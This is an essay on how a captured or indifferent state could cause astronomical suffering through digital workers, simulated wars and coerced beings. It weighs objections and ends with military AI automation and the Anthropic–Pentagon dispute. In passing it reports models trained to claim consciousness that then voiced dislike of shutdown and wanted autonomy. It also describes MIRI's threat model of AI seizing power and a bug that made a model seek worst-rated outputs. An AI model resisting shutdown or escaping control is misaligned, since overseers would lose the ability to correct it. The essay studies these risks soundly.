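A government could cause immense suffering without cruel or fanatical people in charge. Farmers keep hens in cramped cages to make eggs cheap, and many s-risk researchers expect the largest future harms to be by-products of the same kind. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes how this might happen with a superintelligent AI that builds its own workers. Applying the argument to states and armies is an inference.

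*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) expresses the danger as the product of three quantities: the probability that a type of AI system is conscious, the number of such systems, and how badly they suffer. If a state ran ten billion digital workers and there was a one in a thousand chance that they could feel, the expected number of feeling workers would be ten million. That average is misleading, because workers of the same design would probably all be able to feel or all be unable to. In that case, there would be a 99.9% chance of no harm and a 0.1% chance of harm to all ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

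### Digital workers and soldiers

Pain exists in animals because it guides their behaviour. Sotala and Gloor reason that a designer who doesn't care about workers' welfare might build pain into them if that were the simplest way to make them do their jobs. Baumann adds that machines may learn more efficiently from both penalties and rewards than from rewards alone, and that a sufficiently complex learner might suffer from the penalties. But a negative score alone is not a sign of suffering, because adding ten points for each step can remove all the negative numbers without changing which behaviour scores best, provided every task has the same number of steps.

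Such workers might also have few pleasures. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as flight or attack, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. In a command economy, a central authority assigns every task and supplies every tool, so it would have little use for workers with resources of their own and might give them only the negative emotions. An army is similar in some ways, since commanders want prepared responses to danger and distrust independent loyalties. But fear also makes soldiers run away, so a military designer might prefer a machine that detects damage and calmly keeps fighting.

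Digital labour would become an s-risk only if the workers could suffer, suffered for much of their existence, and the state ran enormous numbers of them. Davidson and colleagues thought that one company might run billions of expert-level copies by 2030. Ten billion constantly miserable workers would take 350 years to reach the benchmark of 3.5 trillion person-years of suffering, which is roughly all the time that humans have lived. If they ran 100 times as fast as human minds, and experienced time accordingly, they would take three and a half years. Space settlement would allow far larger numbers. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of those minds suffered constantly, they would reach the benchmark in about four months.

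### Simulated wars

A state with enough computing power might simulate an enemy population to learn how it would respond to a blockade, a bombing campaign or an offer of peace. Bostrom called the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". In his example, an AI creates simulated people detailed enough to be conscious, places them in various situations to study their psychology, and then destroys them.

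The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that more detailed simulations would make forecasts more accurate and might also make the simulated beings able to feel. Planners might leave the suffering in to keep the simulation accurate. For example, if nobody in a simulated city felt fear or grief, the simulation might be a poor guide to when the real city would surrender.

One simulated year of war in a country of 100 million people contains 100 million person-years. If everyone in it were miserable, 35,000 runs would reach the benchmark, and planners comparing many strategies under many assumptions might want that many. But this many runs would be enough only if accurate forecasts required simulating a feeling mind for each citizen, and economists already forecast the behaviour of whole populations without modelling individual brains. If planners simulated 1,000 leaders in detail and used statistics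 for everyone else, they would need 3.5 billion runs to reach the benchmark.

Simulations of evolution could involve many more victims. In the Center's example, a civilisation simulates the evolution of different kinds of life to predict what others in space might be like, so that it can avoid harmful encounters with them. Each run could contain many generations of animals that starve or are killed by predators.

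War simulators raise this problem even when used peacefully. Rivals who let a simulator decide a dispute would spare their real soldiers, but the simulated war would still harm the simulated soldiers if they could feel.

### Coerced humans and animals

A captured state could also force people to work, or use people and animals in weapons and medical research. Slave traders shipped close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic, which shows how much suffering an economic motive can cause. Automation weakens that motive, though. Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, observes that industrialisation reduced the demand for forced labour because machines did the work more effectively. A state with advanced automation would need living bodies mainly for food and experiments, such as testing a biological weapon or a vaccine against it.

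This route is the least likely of the three to reach the scale of an s-risk. A state of ordinary size would hold too few people, as would the imagined regime of 26 million. Even a hundredfold increase in animal farming might fall short of Baumann's definition. That increase would mean killing about seven trillion land animals a year, which would take about 100 planets farming at Earth's present rate. The state would have to settle space and still find animals useful there. But this is the only route whose victims can certainly suffer.

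### Secrecy and competition

Fernandez and colleagues report that the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen favours public funding for research on conscious AI because private laboratories might escape public scrutiny. Developers might also suppress evidence of consciousness to avoid regulation. Public funding would not ensure public scrutiny of a military programme, since taxpayers also fund secret weapons. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) note in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* that outside researchers already cannot closely inspect the internal workings of the latest AI models. If a system were classified, they could not observe its behaviour either.

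People inside a weapons programme might have no reason to check whether its systems can suffer. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas's argument that even organisations that do not study consciousness need policies on creating it inadvertently. A weapons programme is a clear example of such an organisation.

Competition could discourage safeguards even if officials knew about the suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite the writer Scott Alexander's example of every country halving its military and spending the savings on infrastructure. Nearly everyone would be better off, but no government has an incentive to go first. How much a welfare safeguard would weaken a state depends partly on whether it uses a fixed share of resources or slows growth. If it permanently took up 2% of a state's computing power, the state would be slightly weaker than an otherwise equal rival.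 If it cut the yearly growth of an automated force from 100% to 90%, that force would be 40% smaller than the rival's after ten years.

War would also make delay harder to accept. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI that prefers to avoid suffering but cares more about settling space quickly. It builds robots that suffer, because designing painless ones would take too long. A wartime government could reason the same way if thousands of its soldiers died during each week of delay.

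### Why the suffering might not occur

Nobody knows whether misery would make digital workers more productive. Bostrom raises the possibility that anxious or unhappy minds would work best. The economist Robin Hanson expects that digital copies of human brains would spend most of their time working and still be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that Hanson's view depends on economic pressure and well-being coinciding. But the pessimistic view also depends on a coincidence, since it requires suffering to be useful. An army would have a particular reason to avoid making its AI weapons suffer, because Fernandez and colleagues list retaliation by mistreated AI systems as a danger to humans.

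Designers might also find ways to leave suffering out. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would move between greater and lesser pleasure without suffering. The simplest solution would be a worker that feels nothing. Fernandez and colleagues think people are very unlikely to create conscious AI by accident, because consciousness is so complex. If they are right, an army with no interest in consciousness would probably never produce it. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that if painless minds are very easy to design, an s-risk from digital labour is unlikely by default.

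A central authority could then require the painless design everywhere. The design might take years to develop, but it would be as easy to copy as any other software. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligent singleton, a single power that no rival could resist, could prevent almost any form of mass suffering if its values led it to. It could adopt safeguards that would put a state in an arms race at too great a disadvantage. This favours concentrated power only if the authority cares about the workers. An indifferent singleton could neglect all of them at once, and no other power could make it stop.

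### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Shiller and colleagues made one of the most systematic attempts to assess consciousness in AI. Their model combines 13 perspectives on consciousness, from formal scientific theories to the informal view that anything that seems like a person is probably conscious. Experts judge how likely a system is to have each of 206 properties, such as internal representations of itself. The model calculates how far those judgements should raise or lower the probability of consciousness under each perspective, then averages the results, weighting each perspective by how plausible other experts find it.

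The evidence counted against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, but not decisively, and under some perspectives it favoured consciousness. It counted much more heavily against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and strongly in favour of it in chickens. Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the exact probabilities, and the plausibility ratings came from a small pilot study. Their model measures consciousness in general, and a being might have experiences without being able to suffer.

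*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) considers good and bad feelings separately. It finds no sign of either in basic language models while they process text, and recommends only documentation and further research for them. It warns against relying on behaviour alone, because a system designed to seem emotional can talk convincingly about feelings it doesn't have.

Asking the systems whether they have feelings doesn't settle the matter. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), whose title states its finding, also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models then expressed a dislike of being shut down and a greater desire for autonomy, neither of which appeared in the training data. Training can therefore change what a model says about itself, and an army that wanted machines it could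 switch off would have a reason to train them to deny having feelings.

Some developers have begun to take precautions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its documentation for the Opus 4 model and let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations. These are inexpensive measures in case the models' welfare matters, and they are not evidence that the models suffer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, however, warns that people who wrongly believe AI is conscious may waste resources on its welfare and find it harder to control AI for safety reasons, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026).

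All this gives some reason to doubt that language models suffer, but it is much less relevant to the minds that matter most to this view. A faithful simulation of a human brain would presumably have many properties that a chatbot lacks. But the simulation could not feel anything if consciousness requires living tissue, and the theories disagree about whether it does.

### Deliberate or incidental suffering

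*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* takes the opposing view, that most of the worst suffering will come from people who want it. Althaus argues that others could pay an indifferent ruler to use a painless method but could not buy off a fanatic, which supports this view. In the online discussion of the essay, one reader replied that wild animals already suffer between a thousand and 10^15 times as much as the victims of any ideological atrocity, though nobody intends their suffering.

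Defenders of the essay answered that wild animal suffering continues mainly because people lack the means to relieve it. They argued that it would become an s-risk only if someone spread wildlife to other star systems and refused every offer to help the animals, which would itself be close to fanaticism. But settlers might spread wildlife without thinking about suffering, and without anyone offering to help the animals.

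Suppose indifferent governments run 99% of all digital minds and a cruel government runs the other 1%. If a tenth of the indifferent governments' minds suffer, along with all of the cruel government's, there are about ten incidental victims for every deliberate one. Deliberate suffering would outweigh incidental suffering only if it were more than about ten times as bad for each victim. If the indifferent governments adopted a cheap remedy and only one in 10,000 of their minds still suffered, there would be about 100 deliberate victims for every incidental one.

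The comparison between deliberate and by-product suffering therefore depends on whether people who do not want suffering will remove it once they can. They would have to notice it and either care enough to pay for a remedy or receive an offer from someone who does. Military control makes both less likely. Outsiders cannot offer to pay for painless methods in a programme they do not know exists, and a government at war is unlikely to let its enemies inspect its machines to check that it has kept such a bargain. The case for expecting mostly deliberate harm is therefore stronger in an open and peaceful world than in a long armed stand-off.

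Factory farming is some evidence for the view that people would neglect suffering, since it has continued for decades even though few people doubt that the animals can suffer. Opponents of this view can reply that meat grown from cells is not yet a cheap substitute, so nobody has seen what people would do if ending the suffering cost them almost nothing.

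## The view that the risk is small or wrongly ranked

Someone can accept that a captured state might cause an s-risk and still think that other problems deserve more attention. Some sceptics think the outcome is too unlikely to prioritise, or expect everyone to lose control of AI before a state could misuse it. Others expect closed regimes to fail, or think that speculation about the far future draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

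### Few people want suffering

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) give the most developed argument that the worst outcomes are unlikely. They compare what future decision-makers will want with what people today would want after long and careful reflection. These wishes could match, be unrelated or be directly opposed. They think direct opposition is by far the least likely, because very few of the countless possible goals are the exact reverse of any given one. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, for example, would have no particular dislike of happy lives.

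Human goals are not random, and some people want others to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this but think most of people's wishes about others are kind, though they admit this is hard to quantify. As evidence, they note that societies have rules against hurting at least some people but not against helping them. They mention malicious and very powerful autocracies only as an example of a low-probability event that makes the future uncertain.

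They add that minds created to be happy or to suffer would probably feel far more happiness or suffering, for the same resources, than minds built to do a job. A few kind powers could therefore outweigh many indifferent ones. Suppose indifferent powers control 97.5% of all resources and cause one unit of suffering per percentage point. Kind powers control 2% and create 100 units of happiness per point, while cruel powers control 0.5% and cause 100 units of suffering per point. Happiness then exceeds suffering by 200 units to 147.5, but the suffering could still amount to an s-risk.

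The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes in its beginner's guide that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, and that the lack of direct evidence for s-risks is a reason to think them improbable. It regards factory farming, which was itself unprecedented in scale, as the closest thing to a precedent, since that one development plausibly caused a large part of all the suffering in history.

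Capture weakens the argument from kindness, which relies on what most people want and on rules that restrain the rest. In a captured state, the wishes of a few people replace those of the majority, and nobody can enforce the rules. The argument also does not cover incidental s-risks. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves say that side effects could be devastating if future rulers are indifferent to some of the beings they affect.

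The probability of an s-risk from permanent totalitarianism may be low. Clare put the chance of permanent totalitarianism in the next century at about 1 in 330. If one in ten such regimes kept its subjects in misery, and one in ten of those went on to create vast numbers of minds, the chance of an s-risk by this route would be about 1 in 33,000.

### Loss of control might come first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, is among the groups most worried that AI will escape human control. In its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher call this the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon. They argue that developers barely understand how their systems work and cannot reliably steer them, so a superintelligent system would take power from humanity in pursuit of its own goals, probably causing human extinction.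 By implication, a government that seized the most advanced AI could not control it, and no state would hold the power that this kind of s-risk requires.

But Barnett and Scher do not dismiss the other dangers. They rate several risks, including the three below, under four possible responses to advanced AI.

| Response to advanced AI | Loss of control | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt to the most advanced AI work | Low | Low | Medium |
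| US government project to control AI worldwide | High | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, but they come from people who consider loss of control the most urgent problem. They favour a halt, which they think would lower that risk and the risk of war, but even then they rate the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium.

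The main reply to this objection is that obedient AI becomes a greater danger if efforts to control AI succeed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence escapes control and, if it doesn't, a 5% chance that a state uses it to cause an s-risk. The overall chance of a state causing an s-risk this way is then 1%. If better safety research cut the chance of escape to 20%, that figure would rise to 4%, unless the same research also made misuse harder. Loss of control would still be the more likely disaster, but preventing it would not remove the risk from states.

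Timing also matters, since a government might entrench itself before anyone builds a superintelligence. The prediction that superintelligence will be lethal also has critics. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) re-examines each step from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment.

Another possibility, between an AI that obeys and one that escapes control, is an AI that was trained to care about suffering but, because of a small error, might try to increase it. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this a "near miss" and gives a harmless example from OpenAI, where a bug made a language model seek the outputs that people rated worst. An attempt to align an AI that almost succeeded could be worse than one that failed completely, because most failed attempts would leave the AI indifferent to suffering.

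How the dangers rank is also a separate question from where extra effort would do the most good. The Center suggests that stopping malevolent people may be easier than predictably influencing advanced AI, because AI may be much harder to understand.

### Closed and fanatical regimes tend to lose

Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan lost to an alliance that included the leading democracies, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Althaus and his co-authors fear fanatical rulers more than most people do, but in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* they argue, for several reasons, that such rulers will probably lose in the long run.

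Dogma leads to bad science and bad strategy. The Nazi nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and the attack on Pearl Harbor united a previously isolationist America against Japan. Fanatical regimes also drive away talented people, and many of the scientists who fled the Nazis helped the Allies defeat them. Such regimes struggle to form alliances because communists, religious fundamentalists and ethnic nationalists tend to see one another as mortal enemies.

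Fanatics also start from a weak position. The paper estimates that liberal democracies control about 75% of world economic output, and says it is next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI.

These weaknesses have not stopped such regimes from building advanced weapons. Nazi Germany produced the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union produced nuclear weapons, partly by letting engineers work without ideological interference. A regime can also steal technology it cannot develop, and the files that make up a trained AI model are an obvious target. It can close its borders to keep its scientists, as North Korea does. Such regimes have difficulty with alliances, but Hitler and Stalin still cooperated for almost two years.

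The disadvantages also take time to matter. Suppose an open society has three times the output of a closed one and grows by 3% a year, while the closed one grows by 2%. The open society will be 3.3 times as large after ten years and eight times as large after a century. If permanent rule becomes possible within a decade, slower growth will have had little effect on which society prevails. Althaus et al. therefore think that fanatics' prospects worsen the longer AGI takes to arrive.

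A more serious weakness of the objection is that the richest open society might itself be captured. Plotters who took over the United States would gain its companies, chips and allies without having to catch up with anyone. The 75% figure is reassuring about North Korea and Afghanistan, but it is not evidence about whether the leading democracies will remain democratic. The objection also does not apply to an open, well-informed and prosperous society that runs on digital minds and ignores their suffering.

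### Harm that is already happening

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns for accountable AI, argues in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that calculations of long-term risk can make any present concern look trivial, because they multiply a small probability by an almost unlimited number of future people. The probabilities are personal judgements about unprecedented events, unlike the known odds of a coin toss, so the results look more precise than they are. The method also gives more weight to harms that are easy to count than to violations of dignity or rights.

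Loi and colleagues mainly have extinction in mind, but this criticism applies at least as strongly to s-risks. If the outcome with the 1 in 33,000 chance above were 3.5 trillion people in misery for 1,000 years, the expected suffering would be about 106 billion person-years, or 13 years for everyone now alive. That figure depends on Clare's estimate and two invented fractions. If each of the three were ten times too high, the figure would be 1,000 times too high.

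The paper's examples of neglected harm include election misinformation, discrimination by algorithms, the spread of data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. Surveillance and military AI would fit the same argument, since governments already use both. On this view, time spent studying hypothetical torment in distant galaxies could have gone to helping people whom faulty systems put on police watch lists.

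There is some evidence that the distant danger does not distract people from the near one. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that participants consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses. According to the University of Zurich, people remained aware of present threats even when they encountered apocalyptic warnings. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a statement by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

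This is good evidence about public concern, but not about money or officials' time, because a grant can fund only one project even if the public worries about both. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. But very little money can have gone to s-risks in particular, since so few people work on them.

AlgorithmWatch's case is better supported as advice about persuasion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Someone who wants legal limits on automated armies might therefore persuade more people by talking about present abuses, even if they worry more about a permanent dictatorship.

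The two sides also agree more than their dispute suggests. Loi and colleagues criticize long-term thinkers for neglecting a chain of events in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments then fail to cooperate, and humanity cannot deal with threats to its existence. The start of that chain closely resembles the gradual removal of checks on power that can lead to capture.

### Cluelessness

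Even if the risk is large, perhaps nobody knows how to reduce it. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. An action taken now has effects for centuries, most of them unforeseeable, and the unforeseen effects may outweigh the intended ones.

*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* gives an example of how making sadists, including cruel rulers, less powerful could backfire, even though it seems certain to help. Sadism may go together with traits that make a civilisation less likely to survive and spread, so reducing it might leave more beings who could suffer. Suppose reducing sadism halved the chance that a civilisation which settles space would torture people on a vast scale, from 2% to 1%, but raised the chance of settling space from 20% to 50%. The overall chance of mass torture would rise from 0.4% to 0.5%. These figures are invented, and the effect on settlement could easily be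 much smaller.

Disagreements about the main danger matter because reducing one danger can increase another. Helping one alliance stay far ahead might prevent a war between automated powers, but it could also leave a future dictator without rivals.

The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that some effects are easier to predict because the world may soon enter a persistent state (a lock-in). Suppose a treaty has a 90% chance of surviving each decade. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 0.003%, so it seems pointless as protection for the distant future. But if the world will settle into either a decent order or a cruel one in 30 years, and the treaty would determine which, it has to survive only three decades, and its chance of doing so is 73%.

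This reply only partly solves the problem, because one still has to know which persistent states are worse and whether a particular treaty makes the better one more likely. The Center acknowledges that both may be very hard to know. It also suggests helping future generations to prevent s-risks themselves, since they will know more. That would work only if people who wanted to prevent suffering still had power, which is doubtful in a captured state.

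### How much weight to give suffering

People who agree on every probability can still rank the dangers differently. Classical utilitarians add up all happiness and subtract all suffering, giving equal weight to equal amounts. Suffering-focused views give suffering more weight, and on the strongest of them no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. The Asymmetry is the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

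Suppose that humanity's future will be worth 1,000 units if it goes well, nothing if humanity becomes extinct, and −1,000 if an s-risk occurs. Suppose also that the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of an s-risk is 0.1%. For a classical utilitarian, the expected loss from extinction is 10% of 1,000, or 100 units. An s-risk would turn +1,000 into −1,000, so its expected loss is 0.1% of 2,000, or 2 units. Extinction is therefore 50 times as important. Suffering would have to count 99 times as much as happiness for the two expected losses to be equal.

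A less optimistic forecast changes the ranking even if moral views stay the same. If the future is worth only 100 units when it goes well, the expected loss from extinction falls to 10 units and that from an s-risk to 1.1, a ratio of about nine to one. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* argues more generally that the priority given to extinction depends on expecting survival to be highly positive, and that a lower expectation would favour work on the quality of future lives.

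Whether to expect a good or bad future is partly a moral question. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which something like present-day humanity settles space and takes animals along. The future's overall value was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. Using the square root gives far more weight to small wild animals, which may mostly suffer. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person then counts for a thousandth of a person instead of a millionth. Other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result.

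Brauner and Grosse-Holz use made-up figures to compare how two moral views would judge the settlement of space:

| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| View that also values happiness | −5 | 100 |

With these numbers, someone who also values happiness should favour settlement if the chance that good people will be in control is above about 5%, while someone with the suffering-focused view should oppose it whatever that chance is.

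For someone unsure which view is right, preventing s-risks is a relatively safe choice, because nearly all views hold that extreme suffering is bad but they disagree about what is good. Some philosophers reply that humanity should first make sure it survives, so that wiser people can work out what matters. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this reply has limited force. Good people who came to accept the suffering-focused view could decide not to settle space, which would change the −10 in the table to 0, but indifferent people would settle it anyway, and the −100 would remain.

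A classical utilitarian might still work on s-risks if progress were easier there. In the example where extinction matters 50 times as much, a given sum of money would do equal good if it removed 50 times as large a share of the s-risk as it would of the extinction risk. That is conceivable because the field is small and its best opportunities may still be open, but nobody has measured it.

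## Can automation replace the people rulers depend on?

People who fear permanent rule and people who fear cruel rulers both assume that a government could stop needing soldiers, officials and workers. Whether that is plausible depends on how much power these groups have over rulers now, how much of their work machines had taken over by late 2026, and whether machines would be more obedient than people.

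### What troops can do to a ruler

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the standard reference on how ordinary people bring down governments, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or make a territory independent. Chenoweth had suspected that only violence brought major change, according to the Harvard Gazette's *why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019).

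Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome.

The article's finding about defection matters more for automation. Among campaigns that faced violent repression, defection by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. The article defines defection as a large-scale breakdown in how the security forces carry out orders, which excludes desertion by individual soldiers. E-International Relations' review of *Why Civil Resistance Works* quotes a smaller figure from the book, a 60% increase in the probability of success. The two figures may be compatible if "chances" means odds. For example, quadrupling odds of one to one gives four to one, which raises the probability of success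 from 50% to 80%, a 60% increase.

Security forces defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. In the rest, Stephan and Chenoweth suggest, officials or other civilians sometimes changed sides instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. Robot soldiers would not protect a ruler against civilian defections.

It is less clear whether peaceful protest causes soldiers to defect. The 2008 article found no significant effect. *Disaggregating Defection* calls the evidence limited and mixed, and finds that nonviolent campaigns make only certain kinds of large-scale loyalty shifts more likely.

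Other researchers have challenged the claim that peaceful campaigns work better than violent ones. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the eight statistical models in Chenoweth and Stephan's book and found that in three of them the effect of nonviolence was not significant by itself. He also argues that historians overlook peaceful movements that fail early, because violence attracts attention. Of 13 South American campaigns that another scholar had listed as missing from the data, 11 were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, say that the book also misreported some results. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables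 in April 2026.

These criticisms are mainly about whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones, which matters little here. But soldiers may abandon a government because it is already losing, so the defection figure may overstate how many rulers a loyal army would have saved.

### Rulers whose armies stayed loyal

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, offer a more direct test. They identified 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded a dictator's removal, the police could not contain it, and the dictator's survival came to depend on the army. Their table of cases gives these totals:

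| What the army did | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Leader still in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale force against protesters | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Withheld force or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 0 |

When the army obeyed, 37% of leaders were still in power a year later, compared with 10% when it did not. If the 21 leaders whose armies abandoned them had survived at the higher rate, about eight of them would have kept power instead of two. The total would have risen from nine to about 15 of the 40, so most of the dictators would still have fallen.

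Croissant and colleagues explain that leaders who fell despite repression had usually lost support inside the regime. The Polish army crushed a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, and the party leader's own colleagues removed him soon afterwards. In Thailand, the king intervened twice after soldiers fired on crowds. In data they cite, only 7% of the autocrats who lost power between 1950 and 2012 fell to nonviolent mass protest, while a third fell to coups by soldiers or other insiders. A ruler who wanted to be safe would therefore have to replace ministers, generals and party colleagues as well as the infantry.

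Of the 13 leaders whose armies attacked protesters before 2000, only three lasted the year in office, compared with four of six from 2000 onwards. Six cases are too few to establish a trend, but other evidence suggests one. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s and has been below 34% since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have been defeated, but this figure covers a narrower group of movements, and the Lab does not explain how it counted.

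One explanation for the decline is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Chenoweth finds it more convincing to look at the movements themselves, which have become smaller and rely too much on demonstrations. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. Movements also neglect general strikes, which disrupt a government more than marches do. Automation would weaken strikes too, since they are powerful only while the government or the economy needs the strikers. But the decline began without robot soldiers, so it is not evidence that machines have already replaced anyone.

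### Madagascar, October 2025

Young people in Madagascar began protesting against Andry Rajoelina's government on 25 September 2025. By the second weekend of October, at least 22 people had died, according to a United Nations count that the president disputed. The German broadcaster DW reported that soldiers from an army unit called CAPSAT left their barracks that Saturday, urged the security forces to refuse orders to shoot, and clashed with gendarmes on their way to join the crowd. Rajoelina reportedly fled the next day. *Madagascar protests* (Taha, 2025) reports that a colonel from the unit announced on Tuesday that the army had taken power.

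DW's *Madagascar* (2025) explains that CAPSAT runs the army's personnel, administration, logistics and technical services. It is not a front-line combat unit. An analyst told DW that Rajoelina had tried to avoid this outcome by putting loyalists in other units, but CAPSAT remained outside his influence. He knew what CAPSAT could do because it had backed the revolt that brought him to power in 2009.

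Replacing this unit's riflemen with machines would not have ended its hold over the president if the same people had supplied and repaired the machines. A refusal to do that work would have taken longer to have an effect, though. Soldiers can stop a massacre the same afternoon by refusing to shoot, but a mechanics' strike might only shorten a campaign of repression. If 2% of the working robots broke down each day and nobody repaired them, 94% would still work after three days, which may be enough to clear the streets, and about 55% would after a month.

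A refusal to shoot also does not guarantee a better government. It can give power to the people who refused, as it did in Madagascar. In four of the six coups that Croissant and colleagues studied, one dictator replaced another.

### What armed forces have automated

The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a March 2026 Washington Post report that Claude, an AI model made by the private company Anthropic, was "deeply embedded" in US military systems and that the Pentagon was using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, so under those terms people still decided when to fire.

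An officer's authority to reject targets means less as the workload grows. If a system proposed 1,000 targets a day and 20 officers each spent eight hours reviewing them, each target would get a little under ten minutes. At 10,000 targets a day, each would get less than one minute. The officers could still refuse, but they would rarely know enough to do so. A government could keep up the appearance of human control by leaving the number of officers unchanged as the list grew.

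Much of what these models do is the work of officials. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article about a later court ruling, mentions government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages. Automating this work leaves fewer analysts who might object or talk to journalists, even if a person still signs every decision.

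Drones have gone furthest in replacing people at the front. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, they have taken over much of the work of artillery and riflemen. A person has typically flown each small attack drone by video link, though some drones can follow a chosen target by themselves over the last stretch, when jamming might cut the link. Crews still have to move, arm, launch and repair the drones, and infantry still have to hold the ground.

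Controlling a population takes different work from destroying vehicles in a field. Police search homes, make arrests, guard prisoners and staff checkpoints for years. Drones can kill protesters but cannot take them to prison, so a government that preferred arrests would still need many people, while one willing to kill on a large scale might need far fewer. If so, the most violent rulers would be the first able to do without police. These rulers would still need workers to supply food and electricity to cities, and these military uses of AI would not replace those workers.

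### Disputes between governments and developers

A government that relies on a company's AI also depends on that company. The clearest test of this so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In summer 2025 Anthropic won a $200 million contract, according to *Firma Anthropic uspěla u soudu ve sporu s Pentagonem*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24. The company refused to let the government use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. ČT24 cites a report that the limit on surveillance also applied to the FBI, the Secret Service and immigration agencies.

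When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of military work. Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about two versions of this measure. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the label in March 2026 and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation. She applied a statute about adversaries who might sabotage government systems. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The law in that case is broader and covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation. The dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

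The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished a critic, while the appeals court held that it had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and at the end of September Lin's ruling appeared to remain in force alongside the appeals court's.

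Neither ruling gives a developer a veto over what a government does with AI. Lin remarked that if the Pentagon had real concerns, it could stop using Claude. If a company withholds its model, the government can look for another supplier or build a model itself. If five companies could each do the job, and each independently had a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is only about 17%. A company's refusal has more effect while its model is hard to replace. In March, after announcing that it would move away from Claude, the Pentagon was still using it in a war.

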